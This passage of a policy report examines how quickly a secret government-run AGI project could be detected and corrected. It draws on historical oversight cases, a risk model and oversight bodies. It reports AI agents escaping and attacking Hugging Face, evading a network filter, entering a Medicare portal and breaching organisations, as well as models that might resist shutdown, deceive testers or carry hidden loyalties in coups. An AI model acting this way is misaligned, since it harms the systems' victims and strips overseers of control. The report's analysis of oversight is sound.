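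Some people think outside checks would survive because the world has many more AI experts today than it had nuclear physicists in 1942. Even then, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on uranium fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. If hundreds of well-known AI researchers stopped publishing, thousands of former colleagues would notice.

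The public is also paying attention. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling on the industry to slow down. It also cites a September poll in which most respondents, including most Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. The polling figures are second-hand, from an opinion column, but there is other evidence of concern. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

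Physical evidence would be hard to hide too. Gladstone AI's interviewees thought a national project's energy use would reveal it, and training the largest models requires huge data centres and chips that depend on suppliers in several countries. The spending would also be hard to hide. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Outsiders would therefore probably know that a national project existed, but not necessarily what happened inside it. A satellite photograph of a data centre would not show that a model had deceived its testers, and Truman's investigators knew about the land purchases for the Hanford plutonium works without learning what they were for.

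Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a better answer to the shortage of outside expertise. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average. If that gap lasted, universities and smaller companies could study models much like the project's and warn of problems that the project's models were likely to share. But Epoch AI could measure the gap only against models whose abilities were publicly known. A secret project might be further ahead than anyone outside realised, and open developers could no longer learn from its products. Studying a similar model also would not reveal a loyalty that someone had added to the project's model.

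Institutions need both the expertise and a motive to challenge the executive. The Church Committee began work months after Watergate, when the CIA had few defenders. Rozenshtein asked Deeks whether Congress would ever restrain AI, given that competition with China is one of the few things both parties agree on, and she conceded that it might not. A national AGI project would probably begin with the support of both parties' leaders, as Chevaline did.

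Deeks hopes that America's military allies could be more cautious, since they can see some of its secrets and it needs their cooperation. She also listed technology companies as a possible check, but by September 2025 she was more pessimistic about them because they seemed to have lost interest in the ethics of their work, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. Companies can still object when the government interferes with their business, as OpenAI did in June 2026, but they could no longer do so if the government took them over.

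### Kokotajlo's case against training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign away his right to criticise the company, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025) that secrecy would make the technology itself more dangerous. He was writing mainly about AI companies, and expected that one might build AGI and keep it secret while using it to speed up its own research. Staff on a classified project would be legally required to keep quiet.

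His argument about safety starts from the fact that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system more capable than people will do what they intend. If the work is secret, only a small group can look for mistakes. Its members would be under great pressure, tend to share assumptions and have reasons to believe that their own system was safe. Outside scientists could not repeat their tests or point out flaws in their reasoning. The experts who wrongly dismissed the idea that nuclear waste could explode were probably sincere too.

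He argues that a few executives and officials would decide what goals to give the AI before anyone else knew there was a decision to make. This would be dangerous even if they had no bad intentions, because the people affected could neither object to the choice nor correct it afterwards.

One objection to openness is that it would help rivals catch up. Kokotajlo used to worry that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. He also thinks the Chinese government would find out anyway, just as Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb while most of Congress did not. The comparison is fair for the project's existence but weaker for technical details, because a spy may steal only some of them, while publishing a method would reveal all of it.

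His case is therefore strongest for disclosing what the systems can do and how developers try to control them, and weakest for publishing the models. Even safety results can help an attacker if they describe how to bypass a model's restrictions. But officials could usually disclose that a model had deceived its testers without explaining how to make it do so.

### Courts, subpoenas and voters

In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered President Nixon to hand over tape recordings of his conversations. He complied, and one of the tapes showed that he had joined in the Watergate cover-up. He resigned 16 days after the ruling. He could have burned the tapes. The court had no means of stopping him except the prospect that Congress, the public and his own staff would turn on him.

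Courts still depend on such pressure. The marshals who enforce federal judges' orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Congress also normally relies on that department to prosecute people who defy its subpoenas. In 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt over documents that President Obama had claimed the right to withhold, and the department, which Holder headed, declined to prosecute him.

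Relations between presidents and judges have since worsened. In April 2025 a federal judge found probable cause to hold the Trump administration in criminal contempt for failing to turn back deportation flights to El Salvador. The administration denied disobeying him. An appeals court panel set his finding aside that August, but the dispute continued. The case did not involve AI, but officials in a secret AGI project would bring to it whatever habits of obeying courts they had at the time.

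An AGI project could also weaken the people inside government who insist on obeying the law. In 2004 Justice Department lawyers made President Bush change his surveillance program, partly because he feared that they and other senior officials would resign. Martin Lederman, a law professor and former government lawyer, told the September 2025 panel that Trump's intelligence staff now have to give him the intelligence he wants or lose their jobs, so government lawyers can no longer act as a check. Virginia Law Weekly also reports Rozenshtein's warning that presidents could use AI to monitor every federal employee's loyalty to their priorities. A president who could replace reluctant lawyers with compliant software would have less reason to fear their resignation. Rozenshtein also thinks AI could help officials apply the law more consistently than they do now.

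Elections are more robust, because the Constitution sets the terms of presidents and members of Congress, federal law sets the election date, and the states run the vote. The 2026 midterms changed control of both chambers of Congress during a public argument over the companies' AI. But an election can correct a secret program only if the winners find out about it and want to change it. Senior members of the armed services and intelligence committees would probably learn of a national AGI project. A new president certainly would, but might keep a powerful tool built by a predecessor, as Churchill kept Attlee's secrecy over the bomb.

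AI could also give the party in power an advantage in the election itself. Rozenshtein thinks a president might use it to tailor government messages to particular voters, since the First Amendment does little to restrict what the government itself says. Voters are free to reject such messages, and a rival candidate could use AI too if companies still sold it. But if the national project were secret, the president's party might have much better systems than its opponents, who might not know it.

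### Power that outlasts exposure

None of the eight American programs whose lags appear earlier in this report helped its managers stay in power. The NSA could copy any telegram it wanted, but it could not use them to stop a Senate committee from publishing its findings. The closest American example of a secret program that protected the person in charge is J. Edgar Hoover's FBI. Hoover ran the bureau from 1924 until his death in May 1972 and kept files of damaging information about politicians. In March 1971 burglars broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania and exposed the bureau's covert campaign against protest groups. Nixon considered dismissing Hoover that year but did not. The Senate investigated the campaign in detail only after Hoover died, and in 1976 Congress limited future directors to ten years in office. Historians disagree about how often Hoover threatened anyone, but the files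 could have protected him without explicit threats if presidents believed he could use them.

AGI could give its owners far more power than a collection of files could. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that seizing a country has always required help from many people, including soldiers, police and civil servants, and that their refusals have stopped coups. If AI systems could do that work, a leader would need far fewer willing people. The paper's main concerns are AI that obeys a leader instead of the law, AI with hidden loyalties, and a small group with much more capable AI than anyone else. Secrecy would make all three harder to notice, and a single project would make the third almost certain within the country.

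Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument is a forecast. It also depends on AI reliable enough to replace people in jobs where mistakes could ruin the plan, and officials might be wrong about whether their AI was that reliable. But a group could escape accountability without openly seizing the state. It might need only enough influence over intelligence, public messages and appointments to keep any investigation from going far.

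Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI systems to refuse to help anyone take power illegally. An experiment that Deeks described suggests that this safeguard would depend heavily on the people who wrote the rules. Lisa Shay and her colleagues asked 52 programmers to turn a speed limit into software and gave them the same driving data. One group was to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The number of tickets varied widely, according to Rozenshtein and colleagues, because programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding deserved one. The legal limits on a president's emergency powers are much vaguer than a speed limit. If the project's managers secretly decided what counted as illegal, the AI systems would refuse only what fit the managers' definition.

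Good intentions would not remove the danger. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, suggests that people mostly behave well because they depend on others with similar amounts of power. Someone who no longer needed anybody's cooperation would escape that pressure. The essay argues that the same applies to institutions, and that a very powerful project would attract people who wanted to control it.

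The most serious reply is that private companies could gain the same power, and that only the state could stop them. Ackerman (2026) uses this argument in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* to call for seizing them. Higdon, in *The CEO and the Spy*, argues that leaving AI to business already shields intelligence and military matters from democratic control. Companies must disclose some things that a classified project would not have to. Anthropic's draft share prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, warns investors that its models might resist being shut down. But Common Dreams cites the same prospectus as evidence that no public body can stop a company that admits to such a risk.

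Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished research note, separates two questions that this reply treats as one: who is fit to hold such power, and who could stop the project if it went wrong. On the first, the note favours governments, because democracies have long practice in controlling political power, while company boards were not designed to exercise it. On the second, a company is safer, because its government starts out with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government's own project has no stronger body above it, except perhaps other countries, which could threaten war or cut off the supply of parts for making chips. The note therefore sees an advantage in a project run by several democracies, because some of them could resist if one became authoritarian, though it does not judge whether such a project would be best overall. However, the members'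 combined control of the chip supply would leave outsiders with less leverage.

The danger would be smaller if no project could pull far ahead. A reader commenting on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an online essay about AI that rapidly improves itself in secret, doubts that a sudden jump is likely and expects strong competition between developers. This is only one reader's guess, but the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted just four years, gives it some support. A single project, however, would reduce the competition that could prevent a large lead.

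### Which conditions are most at risk

The condition most at risk is that nobody gains lasting power, and losing it would do the most damage because the others depend on it. An official who can ignore a court, outlast an election or discredit a hostile newspaper has little to fear from exposure. The next most at risk is the existence of rival centres of power. A merger would immediately remove the rival companies, even if the project's technology disappointed, but Congress, the states and foreign governments would still exist.

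Outsiders' ability to understand the evidence is also at serious risk, but officials could protect it more easily. A law that gave independent experts clearances, access to the models and their own computing power would restore much of it. Obedience to the courts is already under strain, and the danger comes more from the people in office than from AI. Elections seem the safest of the five for now, because a secret project could not cancel one without revealing itself. But if the project had already given its owners lasting power, an election held on time would not be enough to remove them.

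## Whether correction would come in time

Courts, elections and outside experts might all survive a government-run AGI project but still correct it too late. That would depend on how long correction took and how soon the project could do something irreversible.

### Four stages of delay

Correcting a secret harm takes four steps. Somebody has to detect it, then disclose it to people who could act. Those people have to make a binding decision, such as passing a law, and the decision has to take effect. Together the steps take L years, which is slightly longer than the correction lag because that lag ends with the decision.

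| Stage | Steel seizure, 1952 | Bulk telephone records | Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | None needed, as Truman announced it | None needed, as judges and some senators knew | Five days at most |
| Disclosure | Immediate | 7 years | Within the same five days |
| Decision | Under eight weeks | 2 years | No binding decision by early December |
| Effect | Same day | 6 months | None yet |

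Secrecy mostly lengthens detection and disclosure. The telephone program took about nine and a half years to correct, and seven passed before the public could prove it existed. But if everyone had known about it from the start and Congress had moved at the same pace, correction would still have taken about two and a half years, so faster disclosure solves only part of the problem. The steel case went quickly at every stage because nothing about it was secret.

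### The chance that irreversible harm comes first

Suppose that irreversible harm happens at random, at a rate of h per year, for as long as nobody corrects the program. Divide the delay into n short periods. The chance of getting through one of them safely is about 1 − hL/n, so the chance of getting through them all is (1 − hL/n)^n. As the periods get shorter, this approaches exp(−hL). The chance that the harm comes before the correction is therefore:

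1 − exp(−hL)

| Total delay, L | h = 2% a year | h = 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5% | 5% |
| 18 months | 3% | 26% |
| 7 years | 13% | 75% |

Seven years is longer than the median exposure lag of the eight American cases (5.6 years) but shorter than their median correction lag (8.0 years). None of the eight reached a binding correction within three months. Correction that fast would probably require an overseer who already had access to the project and the power to stop it.

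Even at the lower rate, a seven-year delay carries about a 13 percent chance of irreversible harm. To keep the chance below 1 percent, correction would have to take effect within about six months at the lower rate and within 18 days at the higher one. Halving the seven-year delay would roughly halve the chance at the lower rate, from 13 to 7 percent, but would cut it by only about a third at the higher rate, from 75 to 50 percent.

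Nobody has measured h. Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said last year that there was a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Neither estimate specifies a time period. Spread evenly over 30 years, Hinton's range gives a yearly rate below 1 percent, but over five years it gives about 2 to 4.5 percent. His estimate covers AI in general and presumably allows for people fixing some problems in time, so the rate for a dangerous project that nobody corrected should be higher. His estimate also leaves out irreversible harms short of extinction.

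Experience so far is little help in estimating h. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, notes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the chance of a year without a catastrophe would be 82 percent if h were 20 percent and 98 percent if it were 2 percent, so we cannot tell from a few such years which value is closer.

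The formula also assumes that h stays constant, which is unlikely while AI is improving. If h began at 2 percent and doubled every year, the chance of irreversible harm during a seven-year delay would be 97 percent rather than 13 percent. If better safety methods halved h every year, the chance would be 3 percent. For a three-month delay, the chance would be close to 0.5 percent in both cases. Any figure for a delay of several years therefore depends on how the risk will change, but the case for acting within months does not.

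### How far AI moves during a delay

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 4.5 times during an 18-month delay and becomes about 23 times as long. If a system could handle a 16-hour task at the start of the delay, its successors could handle about nine weeks of full-time work by the end.

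| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2 times | 71 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 23 times |
| 196 days | 1.4 times | 7 times |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time of AI time horizons at 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. Later estimates fall between these figures. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months, using a stricter measure that requires an 80 percent success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

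These figures are least reliable for the newest models. In March METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May it reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The trend may therefore have sped up or slowed down since then undetected. A longer horizon also does not make a system proportionately more dangerous, since some long tasks, such as nine weeks of work on accounting software, are harmless.

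Officials who learned about a project only after seven years would be judging systems very different from the ones its founders had approved, even if progress were far slower than one doubling every four months. That trend can't realistically be extended over the historical lags, because seven years would contain 21 doublings, an increase of about two million times. Something would surely interrupt it before then, such as a shortage of chips, power or money.

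### Slow and fast forecasts

A secret project that began in January 2027 would have 14 months before March 2028, the target date in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) for building an automated AI researcher. Of the eight American cases, only Castle Bravo and Abu Ghraib led to a binding correction that quickly, and in both the harm became public within months. On the fast view, a project that hid its harms as well as the other six did would not be corrected from outside before AI could do much of its own research.

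Other warnings are more urgent. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down because he feared that AI agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to 12 months, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Hinton thinks Congress has "maybe a year" to act. Both men have followed AI closely, but their timelines are judgments rather than measurements, and Amodei's company sells AI.

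Slower forecasts leave more time for correction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records, assuming it arrives before 2100. By January 2047, five of the eight cases would have reached a correction. MKULTRA would have taken nearly three years longer, and SHAMROCK and the plutonium injections far longer than that. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

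A late date for AGI would not make a project safe in the meantime, because a system that fell well short of AGI might still help someone release a pathogen. It also would not give the public longer to discover a particular danger once it appeared. If a project first built a system capable of escaping its controls in 2045, the public would need to find out that year. A late date would, however, give earlier, smaller scandals time to produce permanent oversight before the worst dangers arrived, as SHAMROCK led to the surveillance court 23 years before the warrantless wiretapping began. That court did not prevent the wiretapping, because the president went around it.

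### How soon the 2026 incidents came out

Private companies built the most capable AI in 2026, and incidents at those companies show how quickly dangerous behaviour can become public when most of the work is not a state secret.

| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The public, 16 July | 3 to 5 days |
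| An OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter | 20 September | The public, by 25 September | 5 days at most |
| An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government, September | 2 to 4 months |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | From April | The public, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By 23 July members of Congress were citing the escape in support of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced that day. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind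 closed doors". On 26 August METR published an independent investigation, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

The two longer delays are harder to excuse. Anthropic announced its models' breaches itself, but *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that they dated back to April. An intrusion into Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, could expose sensitive records about people who had never dealt with OpenAI. Delays of two to four months are still far shorter than most of the historical ones, but the comparison is biased towards the companies because a serious incident from 2025 might still be hidden.

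### What a classified project could have told the public

Hugging Face would have been free to report the attack even if a classified project had been behind it. Like the fishermen of the Lucky Dragon, it could see the harm, analyse it with its own experts and speak to the press. The three organisations that Anthropic's models entered could have done the same if they had noticed the intrusions.

If the government had run OpenAI's project, the logs connecting the agents to the attack would have been classified, and an employee who gave them to a reporter would have risked prosecution under the Espionage Act. METR's investigators would have needed clearances, and the government could have kept their report secret. The public would have known that somebody had attacked Hugging Face, but would probably have suspected criminals or a foreign state. Hugging Face might have asked the FBI to investigate,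 but the FBI is also part of the executive branch, and the president could have told it to drop the matter.

Officials could have told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion in confidence, since the two countries routinely share intelligence. Australia could then have secured the portal, perhaps faster than it did. But the patients and the Australian press would have depended on their own government to tell them, and that government would have had its own reasons to protect the relationship.

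A victim outside the project can therefore alert people to a problem but often cannot get the full facts disclosed. Many AI harms would have no victim who noticed them. An agent that copied files without damaging them, or a model that deceived its testers inside the laboratory, would leave evidence only in the project's own records. In 2026 the companies could publish such findings when they chose to, but in a classified project someone with the authority to declassify them would have to agree.

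### The political clock

After the July attack, the Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), published on 27 July, criticized people for treating the escape as a mistake to learn from rather than a reason for new rules. The FRONTIER Act was already under way. Its sponsors had released a much larger draft on 4 June, according to Saxena, and then divided it into separate bills so that each committee could consider its own part. In September Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a hearing on the safety bill in November and a vote by the full House on a combined package in December.

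The midterm elections fell on 3 November, 16 weeks after the attack. Voters gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question covered AI and data centres together, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills or land rather than escaped agents.

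The timing was partly luck. Congressional elections come every two years, so an incident at a random moment is on average a year away from the next one, and new members take their seats two months after the vote. If the Hugging Face attack had happened in December 2026, voters would have had to wait 23 months. Voters can also respond only to what they know. If a classified project had been behind the attack, they would have voted without knowing that AI was involved.

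When the new Congress meets in January 2027, nearly six months will have passed since the attack. Congress can hold hearings quickly. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December, five weeks after the New York Times reported his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Passing laws takes longer. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on which ideas might make it into a final bill. They have not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced one bipartisan proposal, the SAFE AI Act,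 on 19 November, when it existed only as an outline.

President Trump opposes measures that might hold the industry back and could veto any bill that passes. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. The Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate.

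A law may also take effect long after it passes. The governor of Illinois signed a safety law for frontier AI on 6 July 2026, but most of its duties apply only from 1 January 2028, including independent audits and the reporting of serious incidents within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Companies need time to hire auditors and write procedures, but the delay of nearly 18 months is long enough for about 4.5 doublings at the four-month rate.

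If Congress passed a federal law by the middle of 2027, which would be quick, and gave companies the same 18 months, the law would apply from about the start of 2029, two and a half years after the attack. The chance of irreversible harm in that time would be about 5 percent at the lower rate and 39 percent at the higher one. If Trump blocked the law and his successor signed it in April 2029, it would apply from October 2030, and the chances would be about 8 and 57 percent.

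The FRONTIER Act would be quicker than the Illinois law in one respect, because it gives officials 180 days to write its main rules. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so it might not cover a government-run project.

### Stopping quickly, and what happens while people decide

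The government has acted much faster than this. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic, a decision that LawAI, a legal research institute, called unprecedented. Anthropic halted access to its two newest models the same day. Officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access resumed on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The executive could move this quickly because it was restraining a private company and did not need to go to Congress or a judge first.

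In a government-run project, the executive would have to restrain itself. A president who learned of a dangerous model and wanted to stop it could do so within a day. Long delays would arise when the president wanted to continue, or when subordinates had not told the president about the danger. In those cases, nobody outside the executive could stop the model as quickly unless a law had already given a court or an independent board the power to order a halt.

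The consequences of a slow decision also depend on whether work continues during the wait. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would stop advanced AI development until a new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Under that bill, bureaucratic delay would lengthen the pause without prolonging the danger. A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would require a government review of powerful models but let a company release its model if officials missed their deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects companies from endless delay but could leave a dangerous model uncorrected if the reviewers are slow.

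The formula leaves out the drawbacks of a pause. A pause would postpone any medical or scientific benefits, and a rival country might not pause. If the rival's project carried a similar risk, an American pause would remove only part of the danger. Most people would accept these drawbacks to prevent an irreversible harm, but not to prevent an ordinary budget overrun, so the kind of harm matters as much as the length of the delay.

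### Which harms can wait

| Harm | What a late correction can still do | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | End the spending | Usually |
| Surveillance | Stop the collection and delete the records | Mostly, unless officials have used the records to hold on to power |
| Accidents | Protect future victims and compensate survivors | For small accidents in part, but not for an epidemic |
| Loss of control | Little, once a system runs on machines that nobody can shut down | Only if operators regain control first |
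| Entrenched power | Almost nothing | No |

Waste is the easiest problem to tolerate when correction comes late. Parliament learned the cost of Chevaline too late to save much, but Britain could afford the loss. A national AGI project might waste far more than £1 billion, but taxpayers could still vote against the people responsible.

Late correction works fairly well for surveillance because most of the damage stops when the collection does. But some people lose things that a later law cannot restore, such as a job or a confidential source. AI could also make the collected records more useful for finding and pressuring opponents.

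Correction after an accident can come too late for the victims but still in time for the country. Only one of the 12 people covered by the 1996 radiation settlement was still alive, though correction did protect later patients. The 2026 cyber incidents were milder, since the victims could close the security gaps and restore their systems. But if an AI model helped someone create a contagious pathogen, the disease would keep spreading after the project had closed.

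Some losses of control are also reversible. OpenAI moved to contain its agents within days of the July attack. But if agents copied themselves to machines across many countries, as Amodei's warning about the internet implies they might, switching off the project's own data centre would not be enough. Correction would have to come before the system could survive without its owners, and nobody outside a secret project would know how close it was to that point.

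The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and says the danger is "the technofascists" who control AI, according to Common Dreams. If she is right, the slow forecasts are less reassuring than they seem, because governments can already use AI for mass surveillance and to manipulate opinion.

Entrenched power is also the harm that the formula handles worst, because it treats L as a fixed delay, while leaders who are trying to keep power can lengthen it. If a president dismissed the project's inspector general in its first year, that would slow detection. Prosecuting a whistleblower in the second year would slow disclosure, and ignoring a court in the third might prevent any decision from taking effect.

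## Ways to oversee a secret project while it runs

An overseer who works inside a project and can halt it doesn't need a leak to act. Since 1946 the United States has tried several ways of overseeing secret work from within, mostly for nuclear weapons and intelligence. The table gives the overseers' legal powers.

| Device | What it lets people see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946–77) | The whole atomic program, without having to ask | Spending and construction, by refusing to authorise them |
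| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records, though some agency heads can block an inquiry | Nothing |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records of counterterrorism programs | Nothing |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nuclear weapons plants, their staff and their records | Nothing, but the energy secretary must answer its recommendations |
| Cleared lawyers in the surveillance court | The legal and factual material the judge thinks relevant | Nothing, but they can persuade the judge to refuse |
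| Automatic declassification | Most records, open to anyone after 25 years | Nothing |

Only the joint committee could withhold something the program needed.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The law that set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in August 1946 also created a committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee it. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The AEC had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed" without being asked, while other committees had to request information. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department for its nuclear work. The committee had its own cleared staff and, unlike other joint committees, could send bills to the floor of both chambers.

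The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had no general veto, but its power over money grew. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) needed the committee to approve an authorising law for major construction, and from 1963 for the AEC's whole budget. Agreements to share nuclear materials with other countries had to lie before the committee for 30 days. Officials who needed its votes usually consulted it early. Its members could also bring staff and act together on what they learned, so they were far better placed than the eight congressional leaders who hear about covert actions. But most other legislators could not see the secrets behind the committee's bills and passed them on trust.

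The committee's inspection of nuclear weapons in Europe shows what this access could achieve. In late 1960 several members toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft carrying American bombs, in one case with a single American soldier on guard. They sent a classified report to President Kennedy in February 1961. In June 1962, about 18 months after the tour, he ordered coded locks fitted to the American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, without a newspaper having to expose the danger first.

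In the biggest decision of its early years, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pushed to expand the weapons program it oversaw. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed. Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, lobbied President Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. The committee later promoted civilian nuclear power too, and in 1957 it produced the Price-Anderson Act, which limited reactor operators' liability for accidents. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued in *Government of the Atom* (1963) that the committee had gone beyond supervising the executive and was making policy with it.

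Its right to information also had limits in practice. In the early years its members chose not to learn how many atomic bombs the country had, because they feared a leak. The plutonium injections stayed secret for nearly all of the committee's life, and the Green Run for longer. If any members knew about them, they did not make them public.

By the 1970s, opponents of nuclear power saw the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as part of the industry. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into one agency to promote nuclear energy and another to regulate it. In 1977 the House gave the joint committee's work to several other committees, and Congress then abolished it. The 9/11 Commission later proposed a joint committee on intelligence modeled on the atomic energy committee, but Congress did not create one.

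McMahon had good information and real power, and he used them to speed the program up because he feared a rival. Members of a joint committee on AGI might do the same if they feared China. McMahon's committee is better evidence that legislators can monitor a secret program than that they will restrain it.

### Inspectors general and expert boards

Under a 1978 law, inspectors general can read their agency's records, subpoena documents and take complaints from staff. The secretary of defense may forbid an inquiry by the department's inspector general to protect national security, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days.

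The CIA's inspector general investigated the secret detention program while it was running. In May 2004, a year and a half before the press revealed the prisons, he reported that interrogators had used unauthorised methods. The agency suspended its harshest techniques, then brought them back. The public saw a heavily censored version of the report in 2009.

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at the Defense and Energy departments, which are the most likely to run a national AGI project. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight sued. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

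The dismissals at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board the same month had a similar result. Trump removed three Democrats, and two of them sued. A judge ordered their return in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the order that summer, leaving the board without a quorum. Congress had given members fixed terms without expressly barring the president from dismissing them, so the judge had to infer that protection. A law on AGI could state it explicitly, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect senior officials from dismissal.

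The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a closer model for technical oversight. Congress created it in 1988 to examine safety at nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five Senate-confirmed members, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety. The Energy Department must let the board into its plants and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them.

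The department has accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations at least in part, but has sometimes been slow to act on them. Its work on a 1994 recommendation to stabilise leftover plutonium and spent fuel took well over a decade. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access to information and staff. The board objected publicly, and in December 2019 Congress strengthened the board's right of access. If the board's existence had been secret, few legislators would have known about the problem.

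### Cleared lawyers and release dates

The surveillance court can appoint outside lawyers with security clearances. In 2018 several of them opposed the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans. The judge found the rules deficient, the government appealed and lost, and the FBI changed them. This happened while the program was running and before the public knew of the dispute.

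The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does not have to appoint an outside lawyer, and it appointed none when the FBI applied four times in 2016 and 2017 to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. An opposing lawyer might not have found them all, because the FBI held the underlying files.

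Since the late 1990s, British courts have used security-cleared barristers, called special advocates, who see the secret evidence against a person but generally may not then discuss it with that person. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that suspects under strict controls must be told enough about the allegations to answer them. An AGI project would raise a different difficulty, because an unsafe model would put the whole public at risk. A cleared lawyer could represent the public without a named client, but Congress would first have to create a court or board with the power to hear the case.

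Automatic declassification is a last resort. American records generally lose their classification after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption. The rule dates from 1995, but officials postponed the first deadline until the end of 2006, when hundreds of millions of pages became eligible for release at once. The rule does not cover nuclear design information, and officials would probably seek an exemption for an AI model's parameters and training methods.

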